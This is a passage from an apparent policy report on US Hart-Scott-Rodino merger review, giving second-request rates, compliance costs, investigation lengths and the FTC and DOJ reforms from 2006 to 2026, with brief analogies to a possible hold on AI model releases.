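| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,580 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 3,413 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 3,029 | 47 | 1.6% |
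| 2023 | 1,805 | 1,735 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 1,973 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 1,944 | 41 | 2.1% |

The rate was 2.4% over the ten recent years combined, compared with 3.0% for 1996 to 1999. ComplexDiscovery's *Percentage of Transactions Resulting in HSR Act Second Requests* (2020) gives the rates for the years in between. The rate was between 1.6% and 4.7% every year from 1990 to 2025.

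The rate of second requests has fallen more since the 1990s than the table suggests, because companies then had to report much smaller deals. The main filing threshold was $15 million until February 2001, when it rose to $50 million. About half of the eligible deals in 1999 were worth less than $50 million, and they received only 17 of that year's 113 requests. Without them, the 1999 rate would have been 4.4%, about twice the 2025 rate. Among deals worth at least $1 billion, the rate fell from 16.5% in 1999 to 3.2% in 2025, though part of that fall is due to inflation and growth, which made billion-dollar deals much more common.

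A change in the filing rules can also raise the rate even if the agencies are no stricter. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002, notified deals fell from 4,926 to 1,187, according to *Selected Hart-Scott-Rodino Statistics FY 1998-2002*, partly because of the new filing threshold and partly because companies were doing fewer deals. The number of deals with a second request fell from 98 to 49, but the rate rose from 2.1% to 4.3%.

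### What happens to 1,000 filings

Scaled to 1,000 eligible deals, the figures for fiscal 2025 are:

| Stage | Actual number | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible filings | 1,944 | 1,000 |
| Cleared to one agency for an inquiry | 189 | 97 |
| Second request | 41 | 21 |
| Enforcement action, including settlements | 16 | 8 |

Neither agency opened an inquiry into 903 of every 1,000 deals. Another 76 went through an inquiry without receiving a second request.

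About one inquiry in five led to a second request in 2025. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*, almost one in three did in 2024, when the agencies opened inquiries into 9.3% of deals. That share was nearly the same in 2025 (9.7%), so the drop in second requests came entirely from what the agencies did after opening an inquiry.

The agencies took 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025. The table omits two of them because nobody had reported those deals under the HSR Act. Five of the 18 began as lawsuits and five as settlements. The companies restructured four other deals and abandoned the last four. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart) counts seven settlements because the DOJ later settled both of its lawsuits.

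The last row of the table covers a different set of deals from the rows above it, so the table doesn't show that 16 of the 41 requests led to enforcement. The agencies count a second request in the year they issue it and an enforcement action in the year they first make it public. For example, the DOJ's suit against UnitedHealth and Amedisys counts towards fiscal 2025, although Amedisys had certified its response to the second request in fiscal 2024. The rows above have a smaller mismatch, since a deal filed in September may not receive its request until October, when the next fiscal year begins. Companies can also change or drop a deal before any request arrives.

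### How staff choose in the first 30 days

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office first checks whether each filing meets the technical requirements. One lawyer or compliance specialist usually reviews the buyer's and seller's filings together, according to *During the Initial Waiting Period*, and a shared computer system lets the DOJ's premerger unit track them.

Staff at both agencies also read the filings for signs that a deal could harm competition. The FTC's 2024 rule gives the example of a merger between companies that sell to the same customers, or soon will. It also describes a merger between a manufacturer and its main distributor, where the distributor also carries competing brands.

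These relationships are not always obvious from the form. Companies don't have to define their market, calculate market shares or offer any antitrust analysis (Collins, 2026, *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*). Staff have to work these out from revenue figures, the companies' internal documents, and calls to customers and competitors.

Staff resolve some concerns with a few calls during the preliminary inquiry. If they still cannot rule out a problem as the deadline approaches, a second request is the main way to keep the deal on hold while they investigate. Staff may therefore issue one because they ran out of time, even if they don't expect to challenge the deal.

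Large deals are much more likely to receive a second request. The agencies issued requests in 4 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion in 2025, and in 8 of 17 in 2024. Ciani-Dausch and colleagues note that 32 of the 41 requests in 2025 concerned deals worth at least $500 million. The buyer's size seems to matter too, since none of the 611 deals in 2025 whose buyer had less than $500 million in assets received a request. Large companies are more likely to have businesses that compete with each other, and any harm could reach more customers, though size alone doesn't make a merger unlawful.

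### Does a low rate mean good screening?

A rate of 2% would be reassuring if the other 98% of deals were harmless, but this is hard to check because nobody investigates most of them. The FTC considers it impractical to list the illegal mergers it has missed because staff would have to investigate completed mergers instead of reviewing new ones.

In a 2023 study that the FTC cites, Keith Brand and colleagues measured how prices changed after hospital mergers. Among reported mergers, prices rose most on average after those that had received early termination. The FTC concluded that the filing form gave staff too little information, while the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the study showed the form was already adequate. The study covers only one industry, but it suggests that some harmful deals passed the first screen.

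A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* finds little sign that the longer filing form of 2025 led to more second requests, since the rates of inquiries and requests stayed close to their usual levels. This is weak evidence about whether better information leads to more requests, because companies filed at least 758 of the year's deals before the new form took effect. Many appear to have hurried to avoid it, with 213 filings in February and only 75 in March. Better information could also have led staff to issue requests in some deals and avoid them in others, with little effect on the total.

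From fiscal 1998 to 2000, the agencies took about 72 enforcement actions for every 100 deals with a second request, compared with about 57 from 2023 to 2025. This decline doesn't support the idea that they issue fewer requests because they have become better at choosing deals, which should have raised the ratio. The comparison is rough because the agencies may not have counted actions in exactly the same way in both periods.

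### Limited staff

The number of second requests may also depend on how many investigations the agencies can run. The FTC had 343 full-time-equivalent competition staff in 1991 and 347 in 2000, according to *Maintaining Competition Mission HSR Transactions, FTE & Dollar Value of Transactions* (2000), while notified deals more than tripled. The number of deals in which the two agencies issued second requests grew much more slowly, from 64 to 98.

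Something similar happened during the merger boom of 2021 and 2022. Eligible deals more than doubled in fiscal 2021, but the number with a second request rose by only about a third. In 2022 the agencies issued second requests in one fewer deal than in 2020, although almost twice as many deals were eligible. They still opened inquiries into 9.6% of deals, by A&O Shearman's count, which is close to the 2025 share. This would make sense if staff could handle more preliminary inquiries but not more full investigations.

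Another possible explanation is that the extra deals in the boom were mostly harmless. Requests also fell when filings dropped sharply in 2023, which one would not expect if staffing were the only limit. In fiscal 2025, the agencies' combined antitrust costs fell by about 10%, from $511 million to $462 million, while the number of deals with a request fell by 31%. A new administration took office that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of smaller budgets from a change in policy.

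### Deals that companies avoid, change or drop

Some companies may never propose a harmful merger because they expect the agencies to challenge it. Nobody can count these deals directly. But Thomas Wollmann, whose work the FTC cites, found that after the filing threshold rose in 2001, enforcement against newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. This suggests that the duty to file had discouraged some of those mergers.

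Companies can also structure a deal to avoid filing. Colleen Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of companies with overlapping products cluster just below the filing threshold, while other purchases do not. The agencies' percentages exclude deals that avoid filing, so a low request rate is not evidence about them. But both studies concern the duty to file, so they cannot show how much of the deterrent effect comes from second requests.

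Other companies file and then resolve the agency's concern before it issues a second request. They may sell the business that worries staff, abandon the merger, or withdraw and refile to allow more time for talks. In fiscal 2025, 148 deals went through an inquiry without a second request, which gives a rough upper limit on how many companies fixed or dropped a deal this way. The true number is probably much lower, because staff would have found no problem in many cases. In 2024, companies abandoned or restructured their deals in 26 of the agencies' 32 enforcement actions, but the annual report does not show how many did so before a second request.

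### The base rate

In fiscal 2025, the agencies issued second requests in 41 of 1,944 eligible deals, or about 1 in 50. In 24 of those 41, the buyer had more than $10 billion in assets. The rate is far higher for the largest deals, so an AI release hold that applied only to the most capable models might also pause releases more often than the average merger rate suggests.

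## What a response contains and what it costs in documents, money and months

Both agencies publish a model second request, which staff adapt to each deal. The Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) has 56 numbered demands, called specifications, though staff include many of them only when they fit the company. The Federal Trade Commission's *Model Second Request* (2024) has 31. Each model is 27 pages long, including definitions, instructions and a certification form.

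Unless it negotiated changes, a company would have to search all its files for every specification, including the files of any business in which it owns at least 25%. Companies usually negotiate a much smaller search, so the model request is a better guide to where negotiations start than to what companies hand over.

### What the agencies ask for

"While Compiling the Second Request Response," a chapter in the antitrust lawyers' handbook *The Merger Review Process*, compares a second request to a long list of written questions combined with a detailed subpoena for documents.

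Both agencies start by asking for organisation charts and staff directories. The DOJ also asks for lists of the people who set prices, run research and negotiated the deal. Companies should send this material early, along with a description of their databases, because agency staff need it to discuss whose files and which data the search should cover.

The written questions cover how the company sets its prices, why it wants the deal and what it plans to change afterwards. If it expects the merger to cut costs, it must explain how, quantify the savings and show why it could not achieve them alone. The handbook chapter advises drafting these answers carefully, since the government may use them as exhibits in court.

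Business documents make up much of the rest. The agencies ask for "all documents relating to" subjects such as pricing, strategy, research and competitors, as well as board minutes and customer complaints. The DOJ generally asks for documents from the past two years, but it goes back ten years for companies that have tried to enter the market.

The agencies also want data they can analyse statistically. The FTC's model request covers individual sales to the company's 20, 50 or 100 largest customers, and sometimes to a random sample of the others. Each record shows the customer, the product and the date. The company must include a data dictionary that explains every field and code. The DOJ warns that handing over an entire database often isn't enough, and it wants to approve a sample of at least 100 records before the company submits the rest.

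Text messages and workplace chats count as documents. The Department of Justice includes every electronic method employees have ever used to communicate for business, even apps that delete messages automatically. The Federal Trade Commission treats an employee's own phone as under the company's control if it holds relevant material. It also asks for a list of the apps each custodian has used to discuss the company.

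Some specifications apply only to certain deals. The DOJ has 13 specifications for mergers that could reduce competition between employers, covering workers' pay, hiring and non-compete agreements. Others apply when a company argues that it would fail without the merger.

According to the handbook chapter, the number of products usually has the greatest effect on the size of a request, followed by the geographic scope of the search. Companies must answer each written question, and many of the document demands, separately for every product. For example, under one line of the DOJ's model request, companies must report annual sales over three years, in units and dollars, for both the US and the world, which comes to 12 figures for one product and 120 for ten.

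A slow response also has to cover more material. If a company complies with a DOJ request within 90 days, it must update its responses to only eight specifications, including those on pricing and the deal itself. After 90 days, it must update its responses to every specification with material from up to 30 days before it complies. An AI developer that kept changing its model during a release hold could have a similar problem, because the testing body might need new results for each version.

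### From custodians to production

The work should begin before a second request arrives. Crauthers and colleagues advise companies filing a notification to tell likely custodians to keep their documents. They also advise companies to start copying files if agency staff signal concerns. The FTC later asks when the company sent the instructions to keep documents.

The company and agency staff then agree on custodians, the people whose files will be searched. A list of 30 custodians means searching more than 30 mailboxes, because the DOJ's instructions extend each search to the person's predecessors, files kept by assistants and any shared databases the person can open.

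Technicians collect the files and load them into review software. Phones and less common applications often take extra time. The software can remove duplicate documents and group emails by conversation, but a company needs the FTC's approval before removing duplicates.

Next, the company narrows the collection to documents that answer the request. If it uses keyword searches, it must tell agency staff which terms it proposes and how often each one appears. It can instead use predictive coding, where people who know the subject label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses those labels to sort the rest.

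Both agencies want proof that predictive coding has worked. One measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found. Another is precision, the share of the documents it selected that were relevant. If a collection contains 100,000 relevant documents and the software selects 120,000 documents, of which 90,000 are relevant, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. Staff can also examine a sample of the rejected documents to see what the company would have left out.

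Lawyers check the remaining documents for legal privilege. For each document they withhold, the privilege log must list its authors, recipients and date and describe its subject in enough detail for staff to assess the claim. If only part of a document is privileged, the company must hand over the rest. Crauthers and colleagues write that these logs can contain tens of thousands of entries and that the agencies demand more detail than opponents in civil lawsuits do.

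Finally, the company delivers everything in the agency's required format. For the FTC, it converts most emails to page images with searchable text and separate fields for details such as the sender and time, and leaves spreadsheets in their original format. It must also translate foreign-language documents into English. If a drive contains a virus, the agency will send it back, which may delay compliance.

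### What the surveys found

The best public figures on cost are old. They come from two surveys of merger lawyers by the American Bar Association's antitrust section. The Antitrust Modernization Commission published the first in its final report in 2007. Peter Boberg and Andrew Dick, of the consultancy Charles River Associates, presented the second in The Threshold (2014), a newsletter for merger lawyers.

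| Median for one company's response | 2007 survey | 2014 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the merger reviews | Around 2004 | 2011–2013 |
| Number of responses | 23 | 17 |
| Custodians | 94 | 26 |
| Pages of written answers | 275 | 64.5 |
| Total cost | $3.3 million | $4.3 million |
| Fees for lawyers and paralegals | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Economists | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Length of investigation | 7 months from filing | 5.9 months from the second request |

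Neither survey used a representative sample. The lawyers in the first chose whether to take part, and only some answered each question. The second went to about 400 lawyers and got 17 responses. Lawyers with an unusually expensive case may have been more likely to reply, and their clients would benefit from lighter requests. Costs also varied widely, from $2 million to $9 million in the 2014 survey. In the 2007 survey the mean was $5.2 million, well above the median, so a few very expensive cases probably raised it.

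The number of custodians fell by almost three-quarters between the surveys, but the median cost rose by 30%. Inflation probably explains much of that rise, though one might have expected a smaller search to cost less. The Threshold suggests that growth in electronic files offset the effort to narrow requests.

The page counts support this. In the 2007 survey, the medians for emails, other electronic documents and paper add up to about 1.7 million pages. The 2014 median was 1.6 million, from far fewer custodians. This suggests that companies were producing about three and a half times as many pages per custodian in 2014 as in 2007, though the 2007 total is rough because it adds medians and few lawyers answered the questions about electronic documents.

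The newsletter gives 126 as the largest number of custodians in the earlier survey, but the Commission's table shows that 126 was the mean. The largest search in the 2014 survey, which covered 171 people, was therefore less of an outlier than the newsletter implies.

For most companies in the 2014 survey, the cost was small compared with the deal, with a median of 0.45% of the deal's value. But a bill of $4.3 million would have been about 5% of the smallest deal, which was worth $85 million.

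These figures leave out employees' time and the cost of delaying the merger. Only two respondents estimated employees' time, and their median was 550 hours for in-house lawyers and 500 for managers and other staff. The Threshold also estimated a national cost of about $400 million a year, assuming 46 investigations with two companies each spending $4.3 million. This may be too low because it uses the median in place of the mean.

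The Antitrust Modernization Commission also collected higher estimates from lawyers, including up to $20 million for complex reviews lasting 18 months. A PricewaterhouseCoopers study of 62 international mergers in 2003 found that companies' outside costs for a US second request were twice those for an in-depth EU investigation. But the Commission called most of its evidence anecdotal and urged the agencies to collect cost data systematically.

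It also thought some of the expense was avoidable. Emails from junior employees, for instance, were often numerous but arguably added little to managers' files. The agencies also used second requests to gather evidence for a possible court case, which encouraged them to ask for more than they needed to decide whether to sue. Very large productions also made work harder for agency staff, who had to find the useful documents among the rest.

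Crauthers and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a second request may still involve five or ten million records after software has narrowed the search. In the 2014 survey, the median company produced about 300,000 documents, and the largest production was 908,000. The 2025 figure comes from the experience of a lawyer and two consultants who work on such responses, and it has no stated sample. It may describe unusually large cases or count records differently. Even so, the gap is so large that the 2014 costs are probably a poor guide to a big merger today.

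### What drives the cost of review

Electronic review cost roughly $0.94 per document, based on medians from the 2014 survey. The median company had 26 custodians and loaded 4.8 million pages into its review software. The documents that companies produced averaged 5.4 pages each. If the loaded documents were the same length, the median company loaded about 885,000 of them, or 34,000 per custodian. The median cost of electronic review was $830,000.

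26 custodians × 34,000 documents × $0.94 ≈ $830,000

The result matches the survey because the price comes from the survey's own total. The calculation is more useful for seeing what happens when one of the numbers changes:

| Scenario | Documents | Review cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 medians | 0.88 million | $0.83 million |
| 94 custodians, as in the 2007 survey | 3.2 million | $3.0 million |
| 26 custodians with 192,000 documents each | 5.0 million | $4.7 million |
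| 2014 medians at half the price per document | 0.88 million | $0.42 million |

The third scenario uses the lower figure from Crauthers and colleagues and assumes that their records are comparable to the survey's documents and that the 2014 price still applies.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the cost, so the one that varies most affects it most. In the 2014 survey, the number of custodians ranged from 8 to 171 across companies. Over time, growth in the number of documents per custodian seems to have mattered more. A company can negotiate for fewer custodians, but it can't change how many messages those custodians have already sent.

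Dropping a custodian saves less than the survey's median cost of $151,000 per custodian. That figure covers the whole response, including work on sales data, written answers and legal arguments, much of which the company would have to do anyway. In this example, each custodian adds about $32,000 in review costs. Some lawyers' fees also rise with the number of documents, so the true saving probably lies between the two figures.

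### Software and AI-assisted review

Predictive coding has become much more common. In the 2014 survey, companies used it in only 4 of the 17 responses and used keyword searches in 14. Both agencies now have detailed instructions for predictive coding, and Crauthers and colleagues treat software-assisted review as a normal part of the process.

It is harder to say how much money this has saved. If software rules out half the documents before anyone reads them, the cost of human review should fall by about half. But electronic review made up less than a fifth of the median total cost in 2014, so even a large saving there would leave most of the bill in place. Companies may also have spent less on each document but collected many more of them.

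Newer AI models could reduce the work further by judging documents without first learning from a large labelled sample. The FTC's rules would probably cover them, since its definition of technology-assisted review includes any algorithm that limits how many documents people must check. A company would have to describe the method in advance, report its accuracy and let FTC staff examine samples of the documents the model rejected. The agency also asks how many documents the software excluded without human review, so it should be able to measure how much review work the software saves across cases.

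### How long investigations last

Two law firms, Akin Gump and Dechert, track how long merger investigations take. The agencies keep filings confidential, so the firms rely on public announcements and cannot count every case.

Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) covers second-request investigations that either the agencies or the companies disclosed, including those that ended without an agency announcement. It appears to count an investigation's duration from when the companies sign or announce the deal, so the total includes the weeks before they file.

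Dechert's tracker covers what the firm calls significant investigations, those with a public outcome such as a settlement, lawsuit or closing statement, and measures each one from the day the companies announce the deal. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) counted only 16 such investigations that ended in 2025.

| Average duration | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Akin Gump, with an agency announcement | 12.3 months | 9.9 months |
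| Akin Gump, without an agency announcement | 11.1 months | 8.2 months |
| Dechert, significant investigations | 12.3 months | More than 2 months shorter |

Akin Gump's overall average for the first half of 2026 was 9.1 months, with 8.0 at the DOJ and 10.4 at the FTC. These averages are based on few cases, since the firm's chart of outcomes shows only 16. The latest Dechert figure is from *DAMITT Q2 2026*, published in July 2026.

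The 2025 averages were unusually high. Akin Gump called its figure for announced outcomes the highest in 30 years, and its averages before 2015 were regularly below eight months. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a trade group's report, quotes a Dechert average of 8.1 months for an earlier period beginning in 2011.

The agencies' own figures for fiscal 2005, which the Antitrust Modernization Commission reported, were lower still. Investigations that led to no enforcement action took an average of 168 days at the FTC and 163 at the DOJ. Those that led to action took 208 and 260 days, respectively. But the agencies counted from the opening of the investigation rather than from the deal's announcement.

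Akin Gump attributes the recent fall to the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews. It also notes that many of the long investigations that ended in 2025 began under the previous administration. Both trackers count an investigation in the year it ends, so closing a backlog of old cases raises the average even if new ones are moving quickly.

The opposite can happen with new cases. Dechert found an average of 10.2 months for deals announced in 2025 and reviewed entirely under the new leadership, according to DealLawyers.com's *Antitrust* (2026). That figure dates from the first quarter of 2026 and excludes deals still under review, which were probably slower. Small samples are also a problem. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026) covered just four investigations that ended in the quarter. Their mean duration was lower than in 2025, but the median was slightly higher.

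The fall in the length of investigations in the first half of 2026 looks real, since both firms found it, but it may not last. In July, the DOJ announced in *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* that it was returning to narrower second requests. Akin Gump thinks this could shorten investigations further, but notes that staff can still demand full compliance.

### Time before and after compliance

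Akin Gump's averages do not separate the time companies take to comply from the time that follows. Other figures allow a rough estimate for an ordinary merger:

| Stage | Approximate days |
|---|---|
| From signing to filing | 21–42 |
| First waiting period | 30 |
| Complying with the second request | 60–90 |
| Final waiting period | 30 |
| Total | 141–192 |

The first row uses Akin Gump's estimate of three to six weeks under the longer filing form, up from one or two weeks before. The time to comply comes from Crauthers and colleagues, who say companies must aim for 60 to 90 days, so many may take longer.

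Akin Gump's 9.1-month average is about 277 days, which leaves roughly 85 to 136 days unexplained. Some companies withdraw and refile before the second request, as they did in 6 of the 17 cases in the 2014 survey. Others take longer than 90 days to comply, promise the agency more time or spend months negotiating a settlement. Only 11 of the 17 surveyed certified substantial compliance, while four received early termination first and two did not certify at all.

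The last stage can take well over 30 days. The FTC sued two months after certification in the Cintas case, and the DOJ sued 11 months after the disputed certification in the Amedisys case.

Cutting the number of documents would therefore save companies money, but might not let them close much sooner. A company that complied in half the usual 60 to 90 days would save 30 to 45 days, which is less than the time this estimate leaves unexplained.

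## The 2006 reforms and what became of them

By the mid-2000s, the agencies largely agreed with companies that second requests had become too burdensome. On 16 February 2006, the FTC announced reforms that applied to every deal notified from the next day. *Reforms to the Merger Review Process* (Majoras, 2006) attributed the burden partly to the shift away from market-share presumptions, because staff now often needed large amounts of data for statistical models. Email and cheap storage had also multiplied the documents that companies kept. A few years earlier, the FTC had received only two responses of more than a million pages in a year, compared with nine in fiscal 2005.

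An FTC task force had spent a year studying the process. It found that the cost of a response depended much more on the number of custodians, the people whose files are searched, than on the number of questions, because many of the costs of searching each person's files are fixed. The main reform was therefore a limit on the number of custodians.

### The offer of 35 custodians

The FTC would presume that a company had to search the files of no more than 35 employees. Until then, full compliance had typically meant searching about 100, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Eases Burden of Merger Review Process* (2006). To get the lower number, a company had to:

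- give staff its organisation charts
- send at least one employee to meet staff and explain who was responsible for what
- describe certain employees' jobs in writing within seven business days, if staff asked
- make someone available who understood the company's data and databases
- hand over its documents and data 30 days before certifying compliance, or agree on another schedule
- promise that, if the FTC sued, it would join the FTC in asking the court for at least 60 days of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other

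The meetings and job descriptions would help staff choose the right 35 people. Majoras wrote that the lawyers who negotiated for companies sometimes didn't know enough about how their clients worked. In return for starting with fewer documents, the FTC got early delivery and the promise of discovery. A company that delivered everything 30 days early gave staff about 60 days with the material instead of 30. Companies could refuse the offer and start the ordinary 30-day period by complying with the full request.

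The limit was only a presumption. If staff thought they needed more custodians, they could ask the director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, and the company could argue against the request. As an example of a case that might need more, Majoras gave a merger between petrol retailers that competed in many local markets. If the director approved a longer list, the company no longer had to deliver its documents early or promise 60 days of discovery.

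The limit also did not cover central files such as contracts, budgets and databases. The FTC set no deadline for staff to name the 35 people, saying that a deadline would encourage strategic behaviour and procedural disputes.

The FTC chose 35 because its experience suggested that would be enough for most deals. It considered basing the number on the size of the deal or the industry but thought that would be too complicated. It also considered searching only the files of people in certain jobs. To test that idea, it reviewed the most revealing documents from past investigations but found no clear pattern in whose files they came from.

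### Documents, backup tapes and privilege logs

The other reforms applied whether or not a company accepted the custodian offer. The FTC would presume that it needed documents from the past two years instead of three. In recent three-year requests, about a quarter of the material was more than two years old.

The FTC also made the search period end earlier. Companies previously had to include most documents created up to 30 days before they certified compliance, and documents about competition or the deal itself created up to 14 days before. The new cut-off was 45 days before certification, so fewer companies would have to search the same files twice. Staff could lengthen the period if a deal required it, and the two-year limit did not apply to data such as sales records.

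Backup tapes hold copies of a company's systems in case of a disaster, and they are expensive to search. A company could now choose to keep tapes from only two days, which agency staff would select. It would have to search them only if it couldn't get the documents from a more accessible source.

Instead of a full privilege log, a company could start by reporting only how many documents it had withheld from each custodian's files. Staff would then pick five custodians, or 10% of the total if that was more, and the company would prepare full logs for them. A company with 35 custodians would prepare five full logs instead of 35. In return, the company had to promise to produce the remaining logs within 15 days of a request if the FTC sued. The FTC could still insist on a complete log from the start.

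### The DOJ's version

The DOJ announced similar changes in December 2006. It used second requests both to decide whether to challenge a merger and to prepare for a possible trial. But only 55 of its 248 second-request investigations from fiscal 1999 to 2005 led even to a complaint, according to its *Background Information on the 2006 Amendments to the Merger Review Process Initiative* (2006). The DOJ therefore offered to postpone much of the document collection until after it had sued.

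| | FTC, February 2006 | DOJ, December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians per company | 35 | 30, and staff could add up to 5 later |
| Who could approve more | Director of the Bureau of Competition | Chief of the section handling the case |
| Discovery if the agency sued | At least 60 days | Usually four to six months |
| Age of documents | Two years | Two years |
| Second search for new documents | Cut-off 45 days before certifying | Only for documents about the deal, if the company complied within 90 days |
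| Backup tapes | Keep two days' tapes | Keep a selection the DOJ approved |
| Privilege log | Full log for a few custodians | Leave out certain documents sent only between the company and its lawyers |

The limit on custodians was part of an optional "Process & Timing Agreement", while the changes in the last four rows were added to the DOJ's model request for all companies. The DOJ's *Merger Review Process Initiative* (2006) stated that it created no entitlements for companies. Staff could decline to offer the agreement in complex cases if a senior official agreed.

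Arnold & Porter, which had lobbied for many of the FTC's reforms, predicted that companies would accept the 35-custodian offer in virtually all cases. But an article on Mondaq warned that companies that expected a lawsuit and were willing to fight it might lose more from the extra discovery than they saved on the second request.

### What the FTC found in 2015

The FTC's *Empirical Analysis of 2006 Merger Process Reforms* (2015) found that companies rarely agreed to all the conditions of the offer. It covered 162 cases and was based on a questionnaire to the staff responsible for merger investigations from fiscal 2006 to 2013. The 60 days of discovery seemed to bother companies most. They were more willing to give the FTC time before a lawsuit, and many promised to wait an extra 30 days after certifying compliance before they closed the deal.

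The number of custodians seems to have fallen anyway. Buyers searched the files of 30 people on average, and the companies they were buying searched the files of 22. Almost 72% of companies searched fewer than 35 people's files. The FTC compared these figures with the median of 94 custodians in the American Bar Association's first survey.

The FTC suggested that the number 35 had become an anchor in negotiations. Companies would bring it up without mentioning the conditions, staff would reply that it was only a suggestion, and the two sides would bargain from there.

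The two-year limit had less effect. Slightly less than half of the requests still asked for some older material, though only under isolated specifications. Staff sometimes needed it to study, for example, a product with a long development time or a market where customers signed a few large contracts.

Investigations did not get shorter, lasting 7.4 months on average compared with about seven months in earlier surveys. The FTC attributed the longer cases partly to slow compliance and settlement negotiations. Some companies were in no hurry to comply because a rival bidder had made their deal uncertain.

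The study has several weaknesses as a before-and-after comparison. The FTC collected no data from before the reforms, so it relied on the bar association's small survey, which also included DOJ cases. The study's sample starts in October 2005, so some of the earliest investigations predate the reforms. The study did not measure costs or page counts, and FTC staff were reporting on their own work.

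Even so, these problems probably can't explain such a large drop in custodians, which also appeared in the bar association's 2014 survey. It is harder to show that the reforms caused the drop, but the timing fits. The Justice Department wrote in December 2006 that, for most companies that complied in full, the number of custodians had stayed fairly constant for several years.

The DOJ's investigations didn't get shorter after 2006 either. Gotts and Rill (2009), in *Reflections on Bush Administration M&A Antitrust Enforcement and Beyond*, give the average length of its second-request investigations by fiscal year. It fell from 248 days in 2001 to 138 in 2003, after the DOJ began encouraging staff to focus on the issues that could decide a case. It was 149 days in 2006, 172 in 2007 and 166 in 2008.

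Some companies still avoided much of the work of complying with a second request. In fiscal 2008, the DOJ issued and completed 16 second requests, and it decided almost two-thirds of them without full compliance.

### The DOJ's promises in 2018

By 2017, the average significant merger review took 10.8 months, up from 7.1 in 2013. Delrahim (2018), then head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, cited these figures in his speech *It Takes Two* and promised to resolve most investigations within six months of filing if companies cooperated. The DOJ would generally search the files of no more than 20 custodians per company and take no more than 12 depositions (interviews under oath). It would decide whether to challenge a deal within 60 days of compliance.

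Companies would have to hand over documents and data earlier and accept a longer period of discovery if the DOJ sued. Delrahim also wanted them to stop withholding large numbers of documents as privileged and then releasing many of them just before a deposition. The DOJ put its terms into a model timing agreement that November. *DOJ Announces New Model Timing Agreement for Merger Investigations* (Heltzer and Evola, 2018) compared it to one the FTC had published earlier that year.

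The DOJ could exceed each of its limits if a deputy to Delrahim approved more custodians, more depositions or more time. Crowell & Moring's *Reform of DOJ's Merger-Review Process* (2018) called these exceptions "escape valves" for the agency.

Delrahim later defended the results in a Justice Department publication, reporting that the average "time to notification" in mergers the DOJ challenged had fallen to 5.7 months. But Akin Gump found that the average length of second-request investigations kept rising after 2018. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Akin Gump's average covers both agencies and includes deals they did not challenge.

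Some delays also had causes that a limit on custodians could not address. In the 2018 speech, Delrahim mentioned coordination with foreign regulators. Another cause was that, before settling, the DOJ increasingly wanted companies to find an approved buyer for any business they had to sell.

Under the next administration, the DOJ took the model agreement off its website. It wrote a new version in 2022 but did not publish it. Collins later obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, and Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026) describes its terms. The 2022 version kept the limits of 20 custodians and 12 depositions but let the DOJ add five custodians. Companies had to wait 90 days after complying before closing. In practice, the DOJ sought promises to wait 180 days, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Implements Expedited Consideration Merger Review Process* (2026).

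### The FTC asks for more in 2021

The FTC changed direction in September 2021, during the merger boom. Companies had reported 2,436 deals in the first eight months of the year, while the agency had about two-thirds as many employees as 40 years earlier. The FTC's *Making Second Request Process Both More Streamlined* (2021) argued that an overly narrow approach to merger review might have let unlawful deals through. Second requests could now cover more subjects, including a merger's effects on workers and the role of investment firms.

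Staff would no longer discuss changes to a request until the company had explained who was responsible for the relevant parts of its business and how it stored its data. Under the 2006 reforms, companies that provided similar information could get a limit of 35 custodians in return. Now providing the information only allowed them to start negotiating. The announcement did not mention the 35-custodian presumption.

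Companies also had to tell staff how they planned to use search software before they used it. The FTC ended the partial privilege log, which it said had made companies' privilege claims impossible to check. Delrahim's complaints about privilege suggest the problem was real. But ending the partial log brought back much of the work that the 2006 reform had removed, although staff could still agree to exceptions.

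According to Crowell & Moring's *More Changes to Merger Review at the FTC* (2021), companies should expect a more rigorous process. Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Announces Proposed Changes to Second Request Process* (2021) reported that FTC commissioner Noah Phillips had raised concerns about the changes.

### Targeted requests in 2026

In 2025, the DOJ's last known model agreement was still the one from 2022. Negotiating with the DOJ had become so burdensome that more companies were complying in full without an agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* (2026). This left the DOJ only the 30 days set by the HSR Act to study their responses.

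In July 2026, the DOJ published a new model agreement as part of its return to targeted second requests. Under an optional procedure, companies first hand over material on the issues the DOJ thinks could decide the case. The DOJ then offers a meeting with its senior officials within 21 days. Within another 14 days, it must tell the companies whether it will close the investigation, narrow the request or continue with the full one.

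The procedure could save a company most of the work of a full response, but the DOJ alone decides which issues matter and whether the first batch is enough. The 35 days start only once both companies have finished that batch. Morrison Foerster warns that a company could lose five weeks if it stops preparing its full response while it waits, though it will save less money if it carries on.

The new model has no standard number of custodians. It has one blank for a list agreed between the companies and staff, and another for how many people the DOJ may add later (Justice Department, 2026). Steptoe notes that lists often exceeded 20 people under the previous model, so removing the number may partly reflect existing practice. But companies have lost a useful starting point for negotiations. This could matter because the FTC's figure of 35 custodians seems to have reduced searches after 2006,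 even when companies had not met the conditions for it.

If companies can't resolve the case early, they must wait 60 days after complying before closing the merger, down from 90 in the 2022 model but still twice the period in the Act. The FTC has announced no equivalent procedure, according to Paul, Weiss, but Akin Gump thinks the agency may be shortening some investigations by looking at a few key issues first.

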